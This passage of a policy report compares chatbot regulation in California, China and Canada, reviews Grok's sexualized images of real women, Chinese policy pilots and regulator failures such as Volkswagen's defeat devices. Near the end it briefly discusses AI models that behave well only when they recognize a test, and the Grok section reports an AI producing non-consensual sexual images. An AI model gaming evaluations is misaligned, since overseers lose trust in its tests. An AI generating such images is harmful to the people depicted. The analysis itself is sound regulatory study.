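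The FTC had more reach but moved more slowly towards enforcement. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test the effects of companion chatbots on children. This was a study, which can support a later case but doesn't stop a company from offering its product. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had opened an investigation that summer into possible consumer protection violations and had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic.

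In June 2026, ten months after the Raines sued OpenAI, Florida became the first state to do so. It accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failing to warn users of its dangers. Florida's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation, because a man accused of a shooting at Florida State University allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. Eight more states sued on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped people plan suicide or violence or failed to discourage them, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, which Tech Policy Press published that month. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

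By the time the states sued, private lawsuits had probably already changed ChatGPT. In September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls that include alerts to parents if a teenager seems to be in acute distress. The company also faced bad publicity and the prospect of SB 243, so the suit wasn't the only reason for the change. Families had filed most of the more than 30 chatbot-harm suits that Bond counted by September 2026, and their complaints gave state officials a detailed record to work from.

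Families outside the United States have used American law too. Kristie Carrier, whose daughter died by suicide, is suing OpenAI and called C-34 long overdue in The Canadian Press' *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). In the same article, the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown said Ottawa must go further against *sycophancy*, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter users. Limits on sycophancy are hard to write into law because warmth that comforts one lonely person may reinforce another's delusion.

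### China's rules for companion chatbots

The CAC published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers must not encourage self-harm, foster dependence or emotionally manipulate people into harmful decisions.

| | California's SB 243 | China's measures | Canada's Bill C-34 |
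|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | July 2026 | Not yet law |
| From first public text to force | 11 months | About 7 months | At least 9 months, if passed by March 2027 |
| User in crisis | Refer to a crisis service | Offer support and help, and contact an emergency contact where necessary | Interrupt and refer to a service staffed by people |
| Usage reminders | Minors, every three hours | Under the draft, everyone, after two hours of continuous use | Could come in later regulations |
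| Companions for minors | Allowed, with limits on sexual content | Banned | Allowed, with protections set by later regulations |
| Main enforcer | Injured users, through courts | Internet regulator | Digital Safety Commission |

China took less time than California to get from a first draft to binding rules, but California started much earlier and finished half a year ahead. China published its first draft only after Newsom had signed SB 243. The theory of many regulators would predict this pattern, in which one state acts early while larger governments wait. The pattern may also be an accident of where Character.AI and OpenAI found their first users.

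China's measures applied to the whole country at once, while most American states had no equivalent of SB 243 when it took effect. This difference is smaller in practice because a company may prefer to offer one product to all Americans, but SB 243 does not require it to protect teenagers outside California.

California's law may protect more kinds of users. It covers systems capable of meeting a person's social needs, which probably includes a general chatbot like ChatGPT. The Legal 500 explains that the Chinese measures exclude customer service and learning assistants that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. That exclusion is sensible for a bot that tracks parcels, but a homework assistant can become a confidant even if its maker doesn't advertise it as one. Raine, for example, first used ChatGPT for schoolwork.

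China's duty to contact someone else is stronger than California's duty to refer the user to a helpline. It could save a person who ignores such referrals. It could also endanger a teenager whose emergency contact is the source of the distress, and users who expect their parents to be told may not confide in the chatbot. OpenAI's parental alerts involve the same trade-off, so the disagreement is more about care and privacy than about levels of government.

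As with filing, companies report to the internet office of their home province. They must submit a safety assessment after a major technical change or when the service reaches a certain size, such as one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A companion app with 90,000 monthly users could stay below the size threshold even if many of its users were vulnerable.

There is no proof that either set of rules works. California won't receive its first annual reports until July 2027, and China's measures have been in force for only five months. The chatbot cases that the CAC publicized during its summer campaign concerned sexual content, which an inspector can find by typing a few requests. Emotional dependence develops over months of private conversation, so a quick test is unlikely to reveal it.

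Few publicly known deaths in China have led to lawsuits like Garcia's, but this is poor evidence that Chinese chatbots are safer, because the courts are weak and the press is censored. A Chinese family can still sue, but the Hangzhou Internet Court has held that a generative AI provider is liable only if it was at fault. The court also held that providers must take reasonable steps to improve accuracy. Relatives can also complain through the CAC's platform, although their reports may never become public.

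### Grok's sexualized pictures

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could reply to a photo of a real woman and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini. Grok often posted the result publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 Grok images. It estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

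The women in the pictures and journalists raised the alarm, and officials could see the evidence for themselves. Detection therefore took days at most.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 January | The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's public image generation to paying users |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok |
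| 14 January | California opens an investigation; X says Grok will stop editing real people into revealing clothes |
| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner extends an investigation of X to xAI |
| 16 January | California demands that xAI stop producing the images |
| 23 January | Thirty-five attorneys general write to xAI |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens formal proceedings against X |
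| 17 February | Ireland's data protection authority opens an investigation |

X announced its main restriction on the day California opened its investigation, before Canada or the European Commission had opened theirs. The threat of action from several governments may have been enough to prompt this, or the company may have been more worried about advertisers and app stores. When Reuters journalists tested Grok in the following weeks, it still produced sexualized pictures for 45 of their first 55 requests, often after they had warned it that the person in the photo didn't consent.

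None of these early steps in California, Canada or the EU was a binding order to stop. In its letter of 16 January, California accused xAI of breaking the law and threatened further action, but the state would have needed to go to court to force compliance. Canada's federal commissioner can't issue orders. The European Commission can impose interim measures and large fines on a platform like X, but opening proceedings doesn't itself impose either.

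Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks of the first wave of abusive images. They acted a day apart, though Indonesia is a unitary state and Malaysia is a federation. Both had a national regulator that could block a website without first winning a court case, which seems to explain their speed better than their constitutions do. The blocks were crude because they also cut off harmless uses of Grok.

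Several laws on such images came just too late. In the United States, the federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 already made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. But platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Canada's Bill C-34 would give social media services 24 hours, and the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* confirms that this includes deepfake sexual images. The EU used the Digital Omnibus to ban AI systems that make such images. A ban acts closer to the cause, because a removal request helps only a victim who has already found the image, and others may have copied it by then.

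Germany could do little about Grok by itself. The European Commission supervises how the largest platforms handle such risks, and Ireland's authority leads on data protection because X has its European base in Dublin. The Federal Network Agency could pass on complaints. Berlin's data protection commissioner had been able to act against DeepSeek only because that company had no office in the EU.

German authorities could still take some action. Prosecutors could pursue people in Germany who posted illegal pictures, and a victim could ask a German court to order X to remove them. A state data protection authority could also have used an emergency procedure under EU law to impose measures on its own territory for up to three months. Hamburg's commissioner did this in May 2021 to stop Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. The board of European data protection authorities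 declined to make the ban permanent or extend it to the rest of the EU, so it expired after three months.

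## Do local pilots and state laws teach national governments what works?

Hamburg's emergency measure against Facebook ended after three months, but a short-lived local rule can be useful to the rest of a country if someone records its effects. The American version of this idea comes from Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). The Court struck down Oklahoma's licence requirement for making and selling ice, but Brandeis argued that a state could "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

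The second half of that argument applies better to ice licensing than to AI. A bad licensing rule in Oklahoma mostly hurt people there, but a state that lets a developer publish a dangerous open-weight model puts people everywhere at risk.

In 2008, after studying China's economic reforms, the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described a process he called "experimentation under hierarchy", in which cities and provinces try out policies and central leaders decide which ones spread.

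### Who can start, refuse and end an experiment

An American state starts an experiment by passing a law, and no other state has to join. The experiment ends when the state's legislators repeal the law, a court strikes it down or Congress preempts it.

In China, a central ministry usually announces a policy trial, publishes guidelines and chooses provinces, which then pick the cities or counties (Wang and Yang, 2021, *Policy Experimentation in China*). In about 40% of the trials studied, local governments could volunteer, at least in part. In the rest, the central government assigned the sites. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80% of new policy ideas first appeared at the local level. The central government later adopted nearly a quarter of those.

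Local officials in China now have less freedom to opt out of policy trials or to try their own approach. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* argues, based on two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment, that pressure from above has turned experimenting from a choice into an obligation. Luo and colleagues found that before 2013, unusually innovative officials had about 8% better prospects of promotion. Afterwards that advantage disappeared, and officials who carried out central orders quickly and thoroughly gained a similar one. A city official who thinks a central AI rule is mistaken therefore has little to gain by testing an alternative.

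About 46% of the Chinese policy trials in Wang and Yang's data never became national policy. Ministries usually stopped expanding these trials without openly cancelling them. If a trial ends this way, officials elsewhere may never learn what went wrong and could repeat the mistake. Repealing an American state law, by contrast, requires a public vote and usually involves public debate.

### What 633 Chinese trials taught Beijing

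The economists Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020 and identified 633 policy trials, involving 98 central ministries and commissions. The trials ranged from carbon trading to farm insurance and lasted a little over two years on average. For each one, they compared the places that took part with those that didn't, then checked whether the policy became national.

China's planning agency says trial sites should be fairly representative of the country. But in 80.7% of the trials, the sites were richer on average than the places left out, compared with about 50% expected if sites were chosen at random. The difference in wealth was statistically significant at the 10% level in half of the trials.

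The economists estimate that politics accounts for nearly half of the skew towards rich places. Officials who took part in a successful trial were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, so ambitious officials had good reason to volunteer. When a ministry got a new minister, provinces where that person had once worked received 28.8% more of its trials. Ministries also avoided cities with recent unrest. The skew was slightly stronger in trials run by one or two ministries than in more complex ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the reason for it were that rich places are better at running complicated trials.

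Once a trial began, local governments spent about 5% more on the policy area being tested, and even more if their leaders had strong hopes of promotion. Other places didn't increase their spending similarly when the policy became national. A trial could therefore show what a policy achieved with extra money and attention that most of the country would never give it.

Wang and Yang found that Beijing corrected for this only partly, so central officials gave policies some credit for results that came from good luck and local leaders' ambition. They looked at counties that received a windfall from land sales during a trial, for reasons unrelated to the policy. If a county's land revenue doubled, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. If a change of local leader raised the incentive to seek promotion by one standard deviation, it became 7.1 points more likely.

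When policies went national, their average effect on economic growth was 74% smaller than at the trial sites. Some of this drop would occur even if every trial were honest, because ministries promote the policies that looked best, and some of those did well by luck. The final version, which Wang and Yang published in 2025, has the same main conclusions about site selection, extra effort and biased learning. The study doesn't show that China would do better without trials, since adopting untested policies everywhere could easily be worse. It also measured economic growth, and local officials may put less effort into a safety trial if safety does less for their careers.

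### A pilot that works only where it is run

Suppose a country has 100 cities, 20 rich and 80 poor, and wants to know whether hospitals should use an AI system to decide which patients need urgent care. In each rich city, nurses have time to check the system's decisions, and it prevents 30 serious errors a year. In each poor city, nobody checks its decisions, and it causes 10 serious errors a year.

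A trial in five rich cities prevents 150 errors, so the health ministry adopts the system everywhere. Nationally, it prevents 600 errors in the 20 rich cities (30 each) but causes 800 in the 80 poor ones (10 each), a net increase of 200 errors a year. If the ministry had chosen the five cities at random, the trial would on average have included one rich city and four poor ones, and shown 10 extra errors.

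Something similar happened with a reform that put counties directly under their provinces and gave them more control over money. Richer counties dominated the early rounds and benefited, but the reform made poorer counties worse off. Wang and Yang estimate that applying it nationwide would have had zero net effect. The trial eventually revealed the problem as it spread to more than 1,100 counties, including many poor ones, and the government never made the reform national. But this took over a decade, and the reform harmed poorer counties in the meantime.

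### What Shenzhen and Shanghai tried

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed China's first local AI laws in 2022, before chatbots like ChatGPT were widely known. Under the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022), companies may try out low-risk AI products that have no national or local standard yet, as long as the products meet international ones. The permission doesn't cover fields that involve national security, public interests or personal safety. This exclusion is sensible, but it means regulators can learn very little about serious dangers from the trials.

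Shenzhen's law requires an evaluation of riskier products in advance. It also creates an ethics committee to write norms and supervise how companies follow them. The city's industry bureau runs the committee's daily work, so the officials who promote AI companies also help supervise them.

Shanghai Municipality's *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022) similarly put high-risk products on a list and require a compliance review for them. Companies with other products mostly have to disclose information first and accept controls afterwards. The city also promised to explore regulatory sandboxes, and its departments may draw up a list of minor violations to handle with a talk instead of a fine. A committee of ethics experts assesses the potential risks of AI in areas such as health and public safety.

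Shenzhen's law directs officials to run "AI social experiments" on how the technology affects people's behaviour, incomes and jobs, and Shanghai's directs officials there to develop ways to evaluate AI's usefulness and social impact. But the annual public report that Shenzhen requires covers progress on its AI industry plan. Neither city appears to have published how many people were hurt by products on trial, or how many products failed an evaluation or were withdrawn by officials.

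Shenzhen's legislators inspected how the law was working and complained, among other things, that officials paid more attention to announcing uses for AI than to putting them into practice, according to *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news magazine 瞭望. The city changed its policies in response, but this lesson concerns industrial growth.

At least eight other provinces and cities are now working on AI laws, and the new drafts adopt the two cities' division of AI uses into high-risk and lower-risk. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar whom 瞭望 interviewed, sees the similar rules as a local consensus that could inform national legislation. The consensus would be more convincing if the cities had reached it independently, or if Shenzhen had shown that its evaluations kept dangerous products off the market.

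The drafts in Hangzhou and Nanjing go further and allow limited trials of new technologies whose risks are still uncertain. These trials could teach more than Shenzhen's, because testing a product that everyone already considers safe reveals little. They also need more care, so officials should decide before a trial starts which harms they will count and how many would make them stop it.

### The ethics review pilot

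From 1 June to 30 November 2026, China's industry ministry ran a pilot of ethics review for AI projects. The pilot applied new rules on ethics committees, which ten government agencies issued jointly, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the plan in *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*. Each participating province nominated one or two cities, which were to set up ethics committees and review centres and test the procedures on real projects. Provincial authorities were to arrange at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects. The pilot was also to produce more than five standards, a database of risk cases, and a network for passing warnings between cities, provinces and the ministry.

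The plan mainly tests whether cities can carry out ethics reviews at all, which is useful to know. A warning network could also help regulators detect problems sooner. But the plan's targets count committees, reviews and standards, so a city could meet them all even if its committee approved every dangerous project it reviewed.

The design also repeats some of the problems that Wang and Yang found. Only provinces with national pilot zones for AI take part, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). These places are likely to have more AI experts than the rest of the country. The cities write their own summary reports, and the ministry rewards high-performing regions with publicity, favourable policies and money. A city that admits its committee missed a serious risk may therefore lose these rewards to one that hides a similar failure. The ministry's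 monthly monitoring could reduce this problem if officials examine the actual projects.

In late August, vice-minister Xin Guobin told reporters that several cities were carrying out ethics reviews, but 成都商报's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查与服务实践* (2026) gives no results from them. The ministry could get some with a small test. It could write 20 realistic project files, hide a serious danger in ten of them, and send all 20 to committees in several cities, including some poorer cities outside the pilot. The share of dangers each committee found and the number of harmless projects it blocked would measure ethics review better than a count of completed reviews.

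### Colorado's unfinished experiment

American states decide for themselves whether to test a policy, so they avoid some of the bias in China's trials. Wang and Yang cite research by Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim, who found that the states that introduce new policies are only slightly unrepresentative. But states in a federation may experiment too little, because each can wait for another to pay for an experiment and then use the results for free. Chinese officials competing for promotion may instead experiment too much.

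Colorado's 2024 AI Act provided little evidence of what works because it never took effect. It would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies using these systems would also have had to assess them regularly and let people appeal against many unfavourable decisions. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They later postponed the start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, with the suits by xAI and the Justice Department still undecided, the state replaced the act with a narrower law.

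The original act therefore never took effect, so nobody can say whether it would have reduced discrimination. If it had been in force for two years, researchers could have compared job applicants in Colorado with similar applicants in Utah, before and after the law. They could also have checked whether employers gave up useful software to avoid the paperwork.

Other states did learn about the politics of AI laws from Colorado. Their lawmakers saw which duties companies would fight and how hard it is to define a high-risk system. In March 2025, Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, well before anyone could have known how Colorado's law worked in practice. These defeats show that broad AI laws are difficult to pass and keep, but they are not evidence that such laws fail to protect people.

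The case also suggests that American states are a little less independent as policy laboratories than Brandeis implied. Washington couldn't order Colorado to end its experiment, the way Beijing could order Shenzhen to, but it could join a lawsuit that made the experiment harder to continue. Colorado backed down without losing in court.

### Copying a law and learning from it

New York revised its RAISE Act to closely match California's SB 53 before SB 53 had taken effect, so it had no evidence that California's definitions would cover the incidents that matter. The Hugging Face break-in later showed that they didn't cover an important one. Copying can still be sensible, since companies save money when two states use the same definitions.

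States also copy one another's laws for reasons that have little to do with results. DellaVigna and Kim found that laws used to spread mainly between neighbouring states, but that since 2000 political alignment has been the best predictor of their spread. Republican states might therefore ignore an AI law from California, and Democratic states might copy it, regardless of how well it works.

Copying is also a problem in China, where local governments mostly copy the central government. Luo and colleagues found that local governments became twice as likely to repeat central directives word for word after 2013, and that industrial policies from the centre were 18–22% less well matched to local industries. For example, some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing told them to. A city that copies a national AI rule in the same way adds no information about whether the rule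 works.

Learning from a law takes more time than copying it. It requires choosing an outcome, such as the number of serious incidents that officials discover within a week, and comparing places with different rules. New York has a shorter deadline for incident reports than California, but comparing the two states would reveal little about which deadline works better, because their laws apply to many of the same companies. Once a developer has prepared a report for New York, it can easily send the same one to California.

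Governments can learn more from state experiments when AI causes harm locally. For example, officials can compare robotaxi crashes on one state's roads with those in another state. Chatbots are harder to evaluate this way. If California requires companion chatbots to be safer for teenagers and a company changes its product only there, researchers can compare teenagers in California with those in Nevada. If the company changes it everywhere, the law protects more teenagers, but researchers lose their comparison group.

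## What happens when everyone relies on one regulator and it is wrong?

Comparing places with different rules can reveal a regulator's mistake, but only if some of those places don't follow that regulator. Older industries offer clearer examples than AI does. European car authorities, the American aviation regulator and China's drug agency each approved harmful products, and many others relied on their approval. In all three cases, someone else responded to the mistake before the regulator did.

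### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned on the full pollution controls during a test and weakened them in normal driving. The cars then emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Volkswagen put such software, called a "defeat device", in 11 million vehicles.

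Repeating the official test would not have exposed the fraud, because the cars would have passed every time. The EPA checked a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory and found nothing. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured exhaust on the road instead. They found high emissions from both older and newer Volkswagen diesels, which cleaned their exhaust with different technologies, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

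The researchers couldn't order a recall, and a high reading on the road didn't prove fraud. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator, took the investigation further. Volkswagen gave them false or incomplete explanations until August 2015, when the truth came out through an employee, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a policy paper on approving advanced AI. The company admitted the fraud that September, after both agencies demanded an explanation, according to the board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The agencies had strong leverage because Volkswagen needed their approval to sell its next diesel models.

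California could act because the Clean Air Act let it set and enforce its own standards for new cars, a rare exception to federal preemption. In January 2016, the state also rejected Volkswagen's recall plan for cars with 2-litre engines, and the EPA agreed that the plan wasn't good enough, according to the EPA's *California Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*.

Europe had many more regulators but did worse. Gardner Web's *Report Cites Lax Oversight, Delays in European Emission Rules* explains that the EU sets emission limits and national authorities enforce them. Once one national authority grants a model *type approval*, an official finding that it meets the rules, the carmaker can sell it in every EU country. The other 27 authorities therefore had little reason to test Volkswagen's cars again.

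A European Parliament inquiry (2017) found that most diesel cars emitted far more on the road than in approval tests. The Lithuanian news site L24 reported that EU countries and the European Commission had known about such differences for more than a decade, but no national authority looked for defeat devices. According to Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's work, the inquiry also found that no country had withdrawn a type approval after the emissions scandal broke.

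Both sides of the argument about centralization can use this case. In California, a second regulator was valuable because it had its own engineers and could refuse a certificate. But extra regulators add little if they have to accept each other's approvals, as in Europe, because one careless authority can then approve a car for all of them.

One remedy for this was to centralize more power, and the EU has since allowed the Commission to test cars, order recalls and fine carmakers. A stronger Commission might also have overcome resistance from national governments, which had delayed stricter tests by six years. But the inquiry also blamed the Commission for failing to make countries enforce the existing ban on defeat devices.

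### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times during a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. A similar fault caused an Ethiopian Airlines flight to crash on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people.

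The FAA had not done the whole safety review itself. Good Morning America reported that Congress requires it to run a programme that delegates some certification work to manufacturers. Delegation makes sense because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else. But Boeing held evidence that the FAA needed. One of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the result "catastrophic".

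Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing hadn't been open with the FAA about how pilots might react. Boeing had also redesigned the MCAS flight-control software without repeating its analysis of possible failures. Both Boeing and the FAA concluded that Boeing had broken no rules, so the rules themselves needed correction.

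Other countries usually relied on the FAA's judgement because it was mainly responsible for overseeing Boeing. After the first crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to regain control and decided that Boeing had to redesign MCAS. In December 2018 it estimated that without a redesign, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing over 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft fly while Boeing prepared the fix, which the FAA expected by July 2019.

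This decision was less reckless than it looks, because the estimate covered 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. At the same average rate, the roughly 300 aircraft then in service would have had about a 2% chance of another fatal crash during the seven months before the fix. The second crash came after three months. That could have been very bad luck, but the estimate was more likely wrong. It assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, and Boeing's simulator test gave a reason to doubt this. If foreign regulators had seen both the estimate and the test, one of them might have questioned the assumption before the second crash.

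China acted first after that crash. On 11 March it ordered its airlines to ground all 96 of their 737 MAX aircraft, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Under Pressure as China Grounds the 737 MAX 8* (2019). The aviation regulator had little new evidence. It noted that both crashes involved newly delivered aircraft and happened during take-off, and a senior official cited concerns from the Lion Air investigation. After the first crash, the regulator had inspected Chinese airlines and asked them to revise flight manuals and give pilots more training, according to Goh of Reuters.

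The FAA reaffirmed on the same day that the aircraft was safe. By 13 March, regulators in the EU, Canada, India, Australia and several other places had followed China instead, according to Business Travel News' *Feng Zhenglin*. The FAA grounded the aircraft later that day. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), the agency said new evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two crashes might share a cause.

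China's centralized regulator provided the independent check that the FAA lacked. Centralization let it ground the aircraft at every Chinese airline with one decision, but the FAA had the same power in the United States, where no state could have done so. China's regulator was in a better position to disagree because it wasn't defending its own certificate.

China may have had motives other than safety for grounding the 737 MAX. Goh notes that Beijing wanted recognition as an independent air safety authority and was developing a rival airliner, although a Chinese official denied that trade tensions played any part. A regulator with a commercial interest might also ground a safe foreign aircraft. The independent check came late, because China, like the United States, had let the 737 MAX fly for 133 days after the first crash.

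### China's drug approvals

China's government created its drug agency to fix the opposite problem from the FAA's, too much deference to local regulators. In the 1990s, provincial authorities approved drugs under their own secret standards. *Regulatory Learning and Its Discontents in China* (Yang, 2013) reports that many set low standards to help local companies. At the national level, the health ministry and a separate pharmaceutical agency had overlapping powers and argued over them.

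In 1998 the government combined these powers in a new agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Its head, Zheng Xiaoyu, brought approvals of new drugs under national control the following year. This was a reasonable response to a race to the bottom between provinces, but the agency's headquarters had only 120 authorized staff, who were supposed to check every existing local approval against stricter national standards.

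Companies and provinces lobbied hard against this, and the agency gave in. In one three-month period it certified 147,900 locally approved drugs as meeting the national standards. Even if all 120 of its employees had done nothing else, each would have had to review about 19 drugs every working day. Centralization gave the provinces' weak approvals national status instead of removing them.

New drugs received little more attention. The agency processed 10,009 applications in 2004, or more than 38 per working day. It had outside experts to review applications, but officials could ignore their advice or find someone with a more favourable opinion. Zheng had also put two of his former secretaries in charge of drugs and medical devices. A company that wanted a doubtful product approved nationwide therefore had only a few people to bribe.

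A court later found that Zheng had taken bribes worth more than 6.49 million yuan and helped eight companies get approvals, according to Xinhua's *Former drug head sentenced to death* (2007). The court also found that six medicines approved under him were fakes.

People had tried to raise the alarm for years. Gao Chun, a pharmaceutical researcher, visited the agency and its predecessor 35 times between 1995 and 2003 to report fraud. He then sued the agency, but a Beijing court ruled that it had no jurisdiction. In 2006 another researcher, Zhang Zhijian, reposted an essay about a company's corrupt dealings with drug officials. The company persuaded local police and prosecutors to detain him, and he spent ten months in custody.

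In two Chinese drug failures in 2006, local officials noticed the harm first, while the national agency could warn hospitals across the country. On 3 May, drug authorities in Guangdong province reported kidney failure in patients who had received an injection made in Qiqihar, in the far northeast. Eleven of them died, according to Xinhua's *Official sacked over fake drug case in Heilongjiang* (2006). In late July, Qinghai province reported the first bad reaction to an antibiotic from another factory. The national agency called for a halt to its use a week later, and two days after that it reported affected patients in ten provinces, according to China Daily (2006).

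The Qiqihar case is also evidence against leaving inspection to provinces. The deaths were caused by a toxic industrial chemical that a supplier had sold the factory under forged papers, not by a bribed drug approval. Caixin's *Toxic Shots Kill at Least Nine Patients* (2006) reports that the factory had passed its manufacturing inspection after the national agency delegated these inspections to provincial authorities. About 1,000 companies had passed in the three years before delegation, and nearly 5,000 in about a year afterwards. A factory employee described staying up all night to forge records before inspectors came.

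Another part of the central system exposed Zheng's corruption. The Communist Party's discipline inspectors had a representative inside the drug agency, but he had become too close to it. In March 2006 they replaced him with an outsider. Arrests of other officials encouraged more people to come forward, and the new representative's team received 886 letters and visits from informers in the first half of the year. Investigators turned to Zheng that December, 18 months after he retired. China executed him on 10 July 2007, as PBS News Hour's *Former Food and Drug Regulator Executed in China* (2007) reported.

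Correcting his agency's approvals took much longer. An agency official said about 150,000 old approvals lacked adequate data from clinical trials and other evaluations. The agency planned to review them as they came up for renewal, which would take until about 2011. The central government increased the budget for food and drug regulation to 3.7 billion yuan for 2006–07, more than it had spent in the previous eight years combined.

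The bribery didn't end with Zheng. In April 2026 a Shanghai court sentenced Chen Shifei, a former deputy head of the national drug regulator, to 14 years in prison for taking more than 46 million yuan in bribes while he held provincial and national posts, according to Caixin's *Former Chinese Drug Regulator Sentenced to 14 Years for Bribery* (2026). Because he had worked at both levels of government, moving approvals from one to the other would not have removed him from the system.

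### When a regulator's mistake lasts

These cases suggest that a regulator's mistake is likely to last if other authorities defer to its verdict, nobody else holds the raw data, and critics can't publish. Each case had a different combination of these conditions:

| | Volkswagen in Europe | Boeing 737 MAX | Chinese drug approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did other authorities defer? | Yes, throughout the EU | Mostly, until the second crash | Yes, approvals were national |
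| Could outsiders get the data? | Yes, by measuring exhaust on the road | Very little; Boeing held key test results | Very little; companies and officials held the files |
| Could critics publish? | Yes | Yes | Only at the risk of arrest |

Access to independent data was enough to expose Volkswagen's fraud, even though European regulators deferred to each other. A free press did much less to expose the danger of MCAS before the first crash, because journalists couldn't measure it from outside. In China all three conditions held, and it took deaths and a change of inspectors to expose the problem.

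Only deference is closely connected to centralization, and it can also occur in a decentralized system, as it did in Europe. The risk of arrest came from censorship and weak courts. A free press could have published Gao's complaints years earlier, even in a centralized country. The comparison also leaves out undiscovered mistakes, which may have lasted longest.

For AI, the clearest parallel is the lack of independent data. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) gives examples of people making tests uninformative, including the diesel scandal and smartphones that boost their performance when they run common benchmarks. An AI system could undermine a test similarly without anybody designing it to, although the paper identified no case in which an AI's own deception had made a test fail and caused significant harm. *Certified Safe* adds that because people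 understand so little about how AI models work, companies have new ways to "defeat" regulators.

If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, ten regulators running similar tests will all miss the same bad behavior. They would need evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, comparable to West Virginia University's measurements of Volkswagen diesel emissions on the road. For a private chatbot, the company holds most of that evidence.

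Neither paper shows that regulators already defer to each other's verdicts on AI, or that critics can't publish. Deference could increase in the United States if Congress preempts state audit rules, because California would then have less power to check AI systems itself, as it did with diesel cars.

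## What have studies of bank, pollution and mine regulators measured?

The Volkswagen, Boeing and drug cases are well known because regulation failed badly, so they can't show how often national and local regulators fail. Researchers have measured this more systematically using years of records on bank examinations, pollution readings and mining deaths.

Centralizing oversight can mean three different things. A national government can write the rules, carry out the inspections, or receive the data directly. These don't have to go together. California could write a safety rule for chatbots, for example, while federal engineers test the models and both governments receive the incident reports. The best-known studies mostly vary only one part of oversight:

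| Industry | What differed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| American state-chartered banks | Whether a federal or a state examiner inspected | The bank and the rating rules |
| Air pollution in Chinese cities | Whether readings went straight to the central government | The city and its instruments |
| Chinese coal mines | Whether central or local government had control | The provinces |
| American factories and waste sites | How strictly rival states enforced the law | Federal pollution law |

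None of these studies tests who should write the rules, so they provide little direct evidence on whether Congress should preempt state AI laws. They provide much more evidence on inspection and data.

Within one country, researchers can follow the same bank or city under both arrangements, without the differences in censorship and courts that complicate comparisons between China and the United States. But companies can sometimes choose their own regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, moved to a different federal regulator after its existing ones had begun to question its property appraisals and riskier loans. If many risky lenders do this, a lenient regulator will see more failures partly because it attracts worse companies. The most convincing studies therefore rely on a schedule or deadline that the company didn't choose.

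### Federal and state examiners at the same bank

States charter most American banks. Under rules that followed a 1994 law, state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many of these banks, every 12 months or, for smaller banks, every 18. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks from 1996 to 2010. The ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 and cover a bank's capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market risk. Because the schedule didn't depend on a bank's condition, federal examiners had no reason to inspect troubled banks more often.

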